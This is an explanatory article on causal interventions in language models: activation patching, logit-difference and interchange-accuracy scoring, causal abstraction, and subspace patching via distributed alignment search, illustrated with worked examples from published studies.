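# Causal interventions on language models: replacing whole token activations or learned subspaces

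## How an intervention on a transformer's activations works

In a causal intervention on a language model, a researcher changes part of the model's internal state while the model processes a text, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the output changes. The aim is to find out which internal quantities the model computes and uses to produce its answer. These experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the algorithms inside neural networks. The replacement state most often comes from running the same model on a different text. The researcher can copy the whole vector that the model computed at one word, or only the part of it that lies in a chosen subspace. Researchers disagree about what copying only that part proves.

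Earlier methods were mostly observational. A researcher would train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe showed that the vectors contained the information, but a network can carry information that plays no part in its output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the wider turn to interventions to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues published a way to score neurons and other components by their causal effect. Neural networks suit this approach unusually well. As *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out, a network is a closed system in which the experimenter can observe and set every quantity, so there are no unmeasured factors, which are the usual obstacle to causal inference. The hard part is finding a simpler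 description of the network.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length: 896 numbers in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tens of thousands in some large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward block), and both blocks add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. If x is the vector at one token position as it enters a layer, then

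- after attention: x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)
- after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running total at a position is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer affects later layers only through what it adds to the stream. An activation, or state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. It is the residual stream vector unless a researcher specifies another component, such as the output of an MLP.

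The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations in full. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", information computed at the landmark's name can affect the prediction only if attention moves it to the position of "in". Changing the activations at the name after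 the last attention block therefore has no effect on the prediction.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use that prompt to explain the method. The base input, whose run the experimenter will change, is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The source input, which supplies the replacement, is "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris". The experiment takes three runs:

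1. Run the model on the source input and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the base input and record the output.
3. Run the base input again, but at a chosen site (a layer and token position, or a set of them) replace the activation with the stored one. The later layers compute from the replacement.

Researchers measure how far the third output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". It usually ends up somewhere in between. They call this procedure an interchange intervention or activation patching, and older papers also use "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" for it or for similar procedures.

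*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives the standard interpretation of the result. If the output shifts to the source answer, the copied activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the base context. If the output doesn't change, this interpretation places the relevant information somewhere else, but Heimersheim and Nanda's analysis of simple circuits implies that a patch can also fail because the answer depends on two components jointly and the experimenter replaced only one.

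An interchange intervention keeps the base text and alters the computation at one site. It measures what statisticians call the indirect effect, which is how much of the text's influence passes through that site. If the researcher instead edits the prompt, changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre", every state that depends on the name changes, and the researcher learns only that the name matters.

Researchers can also disrupt an activation by setting it to zero or adding random noise. But one activation carries many facts at once, such as that the prompt is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting the activation to zero removes all of them, so the model may fail for a reason unrelated to what the researchers are studying. In an interchange intervention, researchers control what changes by choosing the source prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "Il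 Colosseo è dentro" as a source to find where the model handles the language of the prompt, the Louvre prompt for the landmark, and a pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" for the attribute being requested. However, the experiment cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's will not find the components that make the answer a country.

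Another weakness of noise is that the results depend on how much is used. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the model can recover the correct answer with slightly less noise than one well-known study used. Zeros and noise may also produce vectors unlike any that the model normally computes. A copied activation has the advantage of coming from a real run, although it may never have occurred together with the other activations in the base run.

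### Two ways to score the result

Most of the experiments report a difference between two logits. For the Colosseum and the Louvre it is

z = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome").

Softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same sum, which cancels in a ratio of two probabilities. The logit difference z therefore equals log(P("Paris") / P("Rome")), also called the log odds. The total effect, T = z(source) − z(base), is the change in z when the source replaces the whole base input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports the effect of a patch, z(patched) − z(base), as a multiple of T. If z is −4 on the base input and +4 on the source, T is 8, and a patch that brings z to +2 has an effect of 6, or 0.75 T.

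Probabilities are a poor measure of a patch's effect, though they look more natural than the logit difference. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and these additions affect the logits almost linearly. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that work against the correct answer. However, a patch that only damages the model may lower the logit for "Rome" without raising the logit for "Paris", and the logit difference z will still rise, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

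Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the model gives the output that a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Researchers usually judge this by the model's most likely token. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a success whenever the patched model prefers the source answer to the base answer, that is, whenever z is above zero. Under that rule, a patch that brings z to −0.5 fails and one that brings it to +0.5 succeeds, though their effects are nearly the same. A patch that brings z to +12, twice the total effect in the example, scores the same as one that brings it to +0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers the logit difference to such an accuracy score. But IIA, which requires a theory of how the model works, measures whether the model gives the particular answer that theory predicts, and log odds between two fixed answers cannot measure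 this.

### Stating the hypothesis as an algorithm

A causal variable is a quantity in a hypothesised algorithm that the model may compute and use. Geiger and colleagues (2021) take a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and suppose that it first computes S = x + y and then S + z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gives 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If S is set to 9 in the base run while z stays at 3, the algorithm gives 12. If some site in the network holds S, copying the activation at that site from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 as well.

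One pair of inputs is weak evidence for an algorithm, because a different algorithm can predict the same output. Here, a rival that adds y and z first and x last would give 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the original algorithm still gives 12, but the rival gives 15. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compared competing hypotheses in this way on a version of GPT-2 small that had learned to sum three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, hypotheses that treat the three numbers as separate variables had high IIA, which suggests that the model had not yet added anything. A hypothesis with a single variable for the complete sum had perfect IIA at every layer. This hypothesis is the least demanding, since it predicts only that the model will give the source's answer, so its success is not evidence about the order of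 the additions.

Hypotheses about parts of a computation make more specific predictions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months. For example, the base could be "two months after April" and the source "six months after October". The paper's algorithm has variables for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer.

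| Variable set to its source value | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| None | June |
| Starting month | December |
| Number of months | October |
| Answer | April |

December is the answer to neither question. A model that outputs it after a patch has combined the source's month with the base's "two", so the patch very likely replaced the base's month and left the number unchanged.

The general idea is causal abstraction. A researcher chooses an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network's state. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that alignment if every intervention on a variable has the same result as the matching intervention on the network. The match is rarely perfect for trained models, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats IIA as a measure of how close it is. When base and source are the same input,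 patching changes nothing, and IIA is simply the accuracy with which the algorithm predicts the model's output.

### Where to intervene and how much to replace

An alignment involves choosing a site and, separately, how much of the activation there to replace. Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation, while subspace patching replaces only the part that lies in a chosen linear subspace, such as a single direction or a plane, and leaves the rest at its base value. In an example from *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, the prompts are about the capitals of Spain and Italy. One argument picks the token, and another restricts the replacement to dimensions 10 to 12 of an MLP's output.

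The amount matters because of a widespread view of how models store concepts, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The activation at the last token of "The Louvre" might be a sum of vectors, with one representing the city, another the kind of building, and another the language of the prompt. Whole-state patching replaces the entire sum. If a subspace contains the vectors for cities, and the vectors for the other concepts have almost no component in it, patching that subspace changes little besides the city.

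There is no reason to expect concepts in the residual stream to line up with single neurons, meaning the individual numbers in a vector, although neurons would be convenient to work with because nobody would have to search for a direction. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that interact with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons inside an MLP do have a special status, since a non-linear function acts on each one separately, but many still respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of one neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost but not quite at right angles. If so, even a well-chosen subspace will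 overlap slightly with the directions of other concepts.

How far the linear representation hypothesis holds is unsettled. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. There are counterexamples to the strong form: several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some small recurrent networks (an older architecture) store token positions in concentric layers. The circle poses little problem for subspace patching because it fits in a plane, but the concentric layers don't fit in a similarly convenient subspace. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues worry that the hypothesis is too restrictive to build into a theory of interpretability.

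The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, location, feature and set of inputs. Their best example is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99 per cent. The information was linearly readable, but the researchers had first probed for colour instead of whose piece it was. Lee and colleagues also distinguish two claims that the literature often conflates: that a probe can read a concept linearly from an activation, and that later layers use it. Only an intervention can support the second claim, so methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*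 (2023), choose a subspace by how patching it changes the output.

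## Replacing the whole activation at a token position

To write whole-state patching as a formula, let h_b be the activation at the chosen site in the base run, h_s the activation in the source run, and Δ = h_s − h_b the difference between them. The patch replaces h_b by

h_b + Δ = h_s.

The replacement's effect on the log odds is G = z(patched) − z(base). If the site covers several layers or positions, the experimenter replaces all of their activations in the same run.

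Layer numbering differs between studies. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a patch "at layer 10" replaces the input to layer 10, while Tanyel and Ayvaz use the same number for a patch to that layer's output. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so the same site can have layer numbers that differ by one between studies.

### A sweep over layers and positions

Researchers seldom know beforehand which site matters, so they usually patch every layer and position in turn. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, ran such a sweep on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 36 layers. Each prompt, 34 tokens long, named a goal and asked whether it was short-term or long-term. In one pair, the goal was to cook a warm dinner for the family or to become a top chef in the city. With the dinner prompt as source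 and the chef prompt as base, the sweep runs as follows:

1. Run each prompt once, storing the source's vectors at every layer and position and recording z for the base.
2. Patch the base run at one layer and one position, and record z again.
3. Repeat step 2 for every other combination of layer and position.
4. Divide each effect by the total effect T, and average over all the prompt pairs.

The result is a map with 36 × 34 = 1,224 cells. At one patched run per cell, the study's 160 pairs take about 196,000 runs, and the researchers did everything twice, the second time with base and source swapped. Cells at positions before the first differing token need no run, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Both runs therefore compute identical states at those positions, and a patch there changes nothing. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which patches between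 paired snippets, starts at the first differing token for this reason.

In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' map, the positions where patching shifted the answer changed with the layer. Patching the words of the goal shifted the answer in layers 0 to 19, and patching the words "short-term or long-term" did so in layers 12 to 26. From layer 20 onwards, the effect concentrated at the last position. Patching there had no detectable effect below layer 20, but the recovered share of T then rose from under 10 per cent to about 80 per cent by layer 27. This suggests that the model processes the goal, relates it to the question, and moves the result to the position where it produces the answer.

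Such maps became well known through causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to look for stored facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored the original state at one layer and one token at a time. The choice between adding noise and using a second prompt affects the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared the two on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, mentions John again as the giver of a drink, and stops before naming the recipient. The model should continue with "Mary". Adding noise and replacing names identified different sets of attention heads, and the search missed the important heads that copy the correct name to the output.

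A later technique, attribution patching, reduces the cost. It treats z as a linear function of the activation near the base run, so that the effect of a patch is roughly

G ≈ g · Δ,

where g is the gradient of z with respect to the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply g and Δ for every cell at once. But a linear approximation is best for small changes, and replacing an entire residual stream vector is often a large one. Attribution patching is therefore more useful for choosing sites to patch than as a substitute for patching them.

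### What the effect measures

G measures the combined effect of everything the source input changed at the site, as the model's own later layers pass it on. Whole-state patching involves no training, so a large effect cannot result from optimising for one. The method can therefore also serve as a reference for the effects of trained subspaces.

The residual stream is a running total, so h_s includes the outputs of all earlier layers, and a strong effect from patching it at one layer may be due to information those layers added. Patching the output of one component at a time comes closer to finding the source of the information. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiment, the effect at the last position rose smoothly from layer to layer when they patched the residual stream, but when they patched only the attention outputs, most of the effect came from layers 21, 24, 26 and 30.

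Even then, the layers that the model normally uses to retrieve a fact may not be the only ones that could retrieve it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested this with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first looked for the earliest layer whose state at the name is sufficient for the answer, by copying that state into all later layers at the same position. In this example it was layer 9. To find which of the layers up to that point the model needed, they then passed Merkel's representation through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with states from a prompt about Bill Gates. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produced "English", Gates's language, but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 preserved "German".

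For most of the facts they examined in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, Hochman and colleagues also found at least one alternative set of layers that could retrieve the same fact, usually deeper and longer than the first. They suggest that this may explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where patching locates it, a known puzzle in model editing.

### Why some sites give exactly the total effect

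Tanyel and Ayvaz call a site complete if it is one of two kinds: all positions of a single layer, or the readout, which is the last layer's output at the last position. They prove that whole-state patching at a complete site always gives exactly T. For all positions of a layer, the argument goes like this:

1. Later layers compute the output from the activations of this layer, together with the weights, the position numbers and the attention mask (which fixes the positions each token may attend to).
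2. The weights are the same in both runs. If the two inputs have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding, then the position numbers and the mask are the same too.
3. After the patch, every activation in this layer has its source value.
4. The later layers therefore perform the same computation on the same values as in the source run, and produce the same output. So z(patched) = z(source).
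5. It follows that G = z(source) − z(base) = T.

The proof for the readout is even simpler. Only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after the readout, and both depend only on that vector, so replacing it with the source's vector gives the source's logits. Neither proof assumes that the model is linear or that the change is small.

The identity also means that patching a whole layer cannot show where a computation happens, because it gives 100 per cent recovery at every depth in any model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call all-position patching of the residual stream uninformative and patch a single position instead. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, patched whole layers of a transformer that predicts values in tables. They recovered about 100 per cent at every layer and described this as consistent with a highly distributed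 representation. The result is also consistent with a model that keeps everything at one position. A whole-layer patch is better used to test the code, since any recovery other than 100 per cent points to a mistake.

### Why one position can give less than the total effect, or more

Patching a single position in a middle layer replaces only part of what the output depends on, because the other positions keep their base values. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two versions of a review differ in an adjective and a verb, such as "sweet" and "cherished". At layer 2, patching just one of the two words has roughly half the effect of patching the whole layer. By layer 10, patching the verb gives only 0.09 T, because the model has been moving the sentiment towards the last word.

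Patching a partial site can also restore more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, on a sentiment task of the same kind, patching the adjective and the verb together restored 120.3 per cent of T at layer 14 and 121.7 per cent at layer 15. The lower ends of the confidence intervals were at least 104 per cent, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. Patching the same two positions at the embeddings, before the first layer, restores exactly 100 per cent, because the inputs differ only there.

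A patch can produce more than 100 per cent of the total effect. Suppose that changing the states at the two words raises z by 6, and that changing the states at all the other positions lowers it by 1. The total effect is then 5. Patching only the two words leaves out the opposing change and raises z by 6, which is 120 per cent of the total effect. The patched run mixes source states with base states, so its z need not fall between the values from the two original runs.

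Tanyel and Ayvaz found this overshoot in only one of seven models, Pythia-410m. In the other six, the highest value after the first layer was between 98 and 100 per cent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found an overshoot in one prompt pair they examined closely. Patching only the last position before the answer gave about 1.4 T around layers 24 and 25, and the overshoot was gone by layer 28.

### One vector carries many features

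Whole-state patching replaces every feature of the activation together, so its effect cannot show which of them mattered. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives an example from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Early in training, Pythia-160M tends to choose the repeated name, John, over the correct one, Mary. At training step 2,000, its mean logit difference (correct name minus repeated name) was −0.753. Dahiya and Blondin took a source prompt with a different name, such as Alice, in place of the second "John", and copied its activations at that position in layers 3 to 5 into the run on the original prompt. The mean difference rose to +0.200, so the model now favored the correct name on average.

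Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the activation with a random vector of the same length, and the difference rose to +0.167, almost as much as with the new name. At the end of training, patching lowered the difference instead, from +3.790 in the unpatched model to −0.333 with a real source and −0.336 with the random vector. In both cases, the effect came from removing the original state, and the content of the source made hardly any difference. The experiment cannot show whether the important part of that state was the fact of repetition, the name itself, or the contribution of a particular attention head.

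A real source prompt can also bring in a feature that the researcher did not mean to vary. In the sweep over short-term and long-term goals, the long-term prompts often used words of achievement such as "top" and "professional". Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that their map may partly show where the model detects such vocabulary. However, the attention block at layer 24 was also the most important one in a separate experiment on choices between sums of money at different dates, which did not involve such words. Vocabulary is therefore an unlikely explanation for layer 24, but it could still explain other parts of the map. The same problem arises within a single hypothesised algorithm when two of its variables share one activation, because whole-state patching replaces both.

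### Matching positions between prompts

Copying an activation from position 12 in one prompt to position 12 in another makes sense only if the two tokens have the same role. The easiest solution is to use prompts that align token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with corrupted text, excludes every example in which the corruption changes the number of tokens. This keeps the positions aligned, but it rules out inserted and deleted words, which may be what a researcher wants to study.

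Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, match spans instead of token numbers. Their dataset schema marks the spans that have a similar meaning in every example, so that examples of different lengths become comparable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use fixed landmarks in the prompt, such as section headings and option labels, and interpolate between them. If a section runs from position a to b in one prompt and from a′ to b′ in the other, position p corresponds to

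p′ = a′ + (p − a)/(b − a) × (b′ − a′).

If a section occupies positions 40 to 50 in one prompt and 40 to 45 in the other, the formula maps position 46 in the first prompt to position 43 in the second. This is the right region, but the tokens at those two positions may not play the same role.

Interpolation also cannot supply a counterpart for tokens that have none. In one of the study's pairs, a 166-token prompt and a 142-token prompt differ only by a sentence in the longer one that sets a time horizon of 8 months. The model chooses $20,000 in 6 months with that sentence and $500,000 in 10 years without it. The alignment matches the sentence's 24 tokens to a section of the shorter prompt that gives other instructions. When the researchers copied states from the shorter prompt into the longer one, the disruption was greatest around the words of the deadline. That fits their conclusion that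 the model stores the deadline there. But the patch also replaced the deadline with unrelated instructions, and Dahiya and Blondin's results with random vectors show that damaging the activations can itself cause much disruption.

Mistakes in matching token positions can distort published results without anyone noticing. CausalGym is a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic features in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that its released code passes the positions of the base and source sentences in the wrong order. The error is harmless if the patched region ends at the same token position in both sentences, but it matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. They re-ran those tasks on five Pythia models. One simple method patches along the difference between the average states of two classes. Correcting the positions raised its median score from 58–78 per cent of the result from replacing the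 whole state, depending on the model, to 96–98 per cent.

### When no single position is enough

Patching one position at a time works well if a single position carries the information, but can miss information that several positions share. Gupta and colleagues observed both cases in TabPFN-2.5, a model that receives a table of labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row. In one task, the label followed the rule y = a × b + c, and the researchers replaced the activation in an attention module at one position at a time. With one row to evaluate, the input had 265 positions. Patching the last one restored the whole prediction, and patching any other had at most a negligible effect. With 64 rows to evaluate, the input had 328 positions, and no single patch restored the prediction.

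Both experiments used the same model and rule, but the score now averaged over 64 predictions, so no single position had much influence on it. The intact and corrupted predictions also differed only slightly, which left little to restore. The failure is therefore at least as much evidence about the measurement as about where the model keeps information.

Their second task is a better example of shared information. The label was the square of the sum of 50 numbers, which the model groups into blocks. Replacing any one block recovered almost nothing at any of the 18 layers, as one would expect when the answer depends on all 50 numbers and each block supplies only a few.

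One remedy is to patch groups of positions. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* treats consecutive changed tokens as one unit, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* patches all the changed positions together, then all the unchanged ones. Larger groups locate the effect less precisely, and a group that includes every position is a complete site, so the result of patching it is known in advance.

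### Interactions between sites

Sometimes a component has an effect only if another one is in the right state. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, reports that patching a single attention head into a corrupted residual stream has almost no effect. The study tested what the heads contributed by also restoring the residual stream at the layer before them.

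Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why experiments on one site at a time can miss such interactions. Take two sites, A and B, where B comes later and reads A's output, and summarise their outputs by the numbers a and b. Suppose that both are 0 in the base run and that B computes b = a unless we intervene on it. Two hypotheses for the model's output are a + b and a + b + a(b − a).

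| Intervention | a | b | Output under a + b | Output under a + b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A only (B recomputes) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The extra term a(b − a) is zero when the experimenter patches only A, because then b = a, and when the experimenter patches only B, because then a = 0. Only patching both sites together separates the hypotheses, no matter how many single-site experiments the experimenter runs.

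Kadu and colleagues calculate how common such hidden terms are among polynomials of degree three or less. With two sites, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching one site at a time determines 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30 per cent undetermined. With five sites, patching this way determines only 16 independent combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4 per cent undetermined. These figures assume that each site depends linearly on the earlier ones. The connections in a real transformer include normalisation and softmax, which make hidden terms harder to construct. In the idealised cases the paper analyses, normalisation can hide only terms of degree five or higher, and softmax cannot hide any polynomial term.

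The researchers then did 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in three trained models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Patching one site at a time always revealed some difference between two of these polynomials, but often very little. In 171 runs, the interaction that their theory singles out was more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square, when they patched both sites. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than for 95 per cent of randomly chosen interactions. These numbers measure how easily an experiment could detect an interaction if it existed, not whether the models have it.

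To find out whether they do, Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test. Let Y(u, v) be the output when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, and let 0 stand for a site's base value. The test computes

C = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

If C is zero, replacing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Patching one site at a time generally does not give either of the first two terms. Measuring the second term requires changing A while holding B at its base value, even though B would normally change when A does.

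They applied the test to two kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small that earlier work had linked to the IOI task. Name Mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers' attention away from the name that occurs twice. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of replacing a Name Mover's output by only 2.62 per cent of that effect's typical size. Individual states could deviate further, with a median worst case of 17.4 per cent. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction in all 8 sentence templates. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical noise. The researchers still call the overall result exploratory.

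For these heads, adding separately measured effects would have been nearly right, as long as each was measured with the other head held fixed. But an ordinary patch of an S-Inhibition head lets the Name Mover attend to a different name and write something else. This is thought to be the main way the two heads interact, and the test was not designed to measure it.

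## Replacing only a learned subspace of the activation

Whole-state patching adds the full difference Δ = h_s − h_b to the base activation. Subspace patching adds only the part of that difference that lies in a chosen subspace:

h_new = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b).

If the activation has d numbers and the subspace has k dimensions, P is a d × k matrix whose columns span the subspace. The columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying Δ by Pᵀ gives k numbers, which measure how far source and base differ along each column. Multiplying by P turns those numbers back into a vector of d numbers. The rank of the patch is k. With a single direction p, the formula becomes h_new = h_b + (p · Δ) p.

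An equivalent form is h_new = P Pᵀ h_s + (I − P Pᵀ) h_b, where I is the identity matrix. The part inside the subspace comes from the source, and the part orthogonal to the subspace keeps its base value.

Two familiar interventions are special cases:

- If the columns of P are columns of the identity matrix, such as (1, 0, …, 0), the patch replaces individual neurons and leaves the others alone.
- If k = d, then P Pᵀ = I and h_new = h_s, which is whole-state patching.

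Every orthonormal basis for the same subspace gives the same product P Pᵀ, and so the same patch. A researcher who has found a good three-dimensional subspace therefore has no reason to attach a meaning to each of the three columns of P.

### An example with two variables

Suppose an activation has two neurons and holds two variables. Variable A lies along (0.6, 0.8) and B along (−0.8, 0.6), which are unit vectors at right angles. The base input has A = B = 1, so its state is (0.6, 0.8) + (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.2, 1.4). The source input has A = B = −1, so its state is (0.2, −1.4). The dot product of any state with A's direction gives the value of A, and the dot product with B's direction gives the value of B.

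| Intervention | New state | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1 |
| Whole state | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | −1 |
| First neuron only | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.24 | 0.68 |
| Second neuron only | (−0.2, −1.4) | −1.24 | −0.68 |
| A's direction only | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | 1 |

For the last row, Δ = (0.4, −2.8), and its dot product with A's direction is 0.24 − 2.24 = −2. The patch therefore adds −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6) to the base state. This flips A and leaves B unchanged. Neither whole-state patching nor patching any set of neurons can do this here, because each neuron carries some of both variables.

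The state (−1.4, −0.2) is also the state that an ordinary input with A = −1 and B = 1 would produce. No input whose variables are 1 or −1 produces the states in the two neuron rows. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove more generally that swapping neurons between enough pairs of natural states will produce a state outside the natural range, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the neurons.

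The clean result in the last row depends on the directions for A and B being at right angles. If their cosine were 0.1 instead of 0, part of the source's B would lie along A's direction, and the same patch would change A to −1.2.

### How distributed alignment search trains the subspace

In a real model nobody knows A's direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a subspace by gradient descent, using a hypothesised algorithm to decide what the patched model should output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the idea with the carry in two-digit addition. The procedure is as follows:

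1. **Write down the algorithm.** It adds the units digits, records whether there is a carry, and uses the carry when it adds the tens. The carry is the variable to look for.
2. **Compute counterfactual labels.** Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The base has a carry of 1 and the source a carry of 0. Running the algorithm on the base with the source's carry gives 32 instead of 42, so 32 is the label for this pair.
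3. **Freeze the model.** The researcher chooses a site and a rank k, and the model's own weights stay fixed from here on.
4. **Rotate, swap and rotate back.** Start with a random orthogonal matrix R of size d × d. Multiply both activations by R, copy the first k coordinates of the source into the base, and multiply the result by Rᵀ. This is the patch formula, with the first k rows of R as the columns of P.
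5. **Train the rotation.** Let the model finish its computation and compare its output with the label. Gradient descent changes R, and only R, to reduce the loss.
6. **Test on new pairs.** Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on bases and sources that played no part in training.

The loss in step 5 is the average of −log p(label), where p(label) is the probability the patched model assigns to the label. IIA is unsuitable for gradient descent because a small change in R usually leaves the model's top answer unchanged.

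When the label is 32, a subspace that carried over everything about the source would push the model towards 77 and produce a high loss.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced DAS, shows how a search over neurons can miss an algorithm that the network implements. Its example is a two-neuron network that computes "p and q". The hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. With "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source, replacing the base's p with the source's should change the output to "true". But copying the first neuron's value from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees puts p and q on separate axes, and replacing the value on the first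 axis then gives "true".

The same thing happened in a network with 16 neurons per layer, trained to classify whether two pairs of objects match in type, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The hypothesised algorithm first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. At the first layer, the best assignment of neuron groups to these two variables found by brute-force search had an IIA of 0.60, while DAS reached 1.00. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the examples that DAS trained on, so they are better evidence that a suitable rotation exists than that it generalises. Later studies, such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), score the rotation on held-out interventions.

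### Choosing the rank

The loss does not determine k in ordinary DAS, so the researcher has to choose it. If k is too small, the subspace may not have room for the variable. For example, a single direction cannot hold a circular representation of the weekdays. If k is too large, the patch also copies other variables. At k = d, every rotation R gives whole-state patching.

The original experiments show both tendencies. In the 16-neuron network, IIA at the first layer was 0.88 with the smallest subspaces and 1.00 with the largest. At the third layer, it stayed at chance (0.50) for every size. The second experiment used BERT, an older language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm had one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies the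 second. At layer 9, IIA rose from 0.96 to 1.00 as the intervention size grew from 64 to 256 dimensions. At layer 11, it fell from 0.92 to 0.86 as the size grew from 128 to 256.

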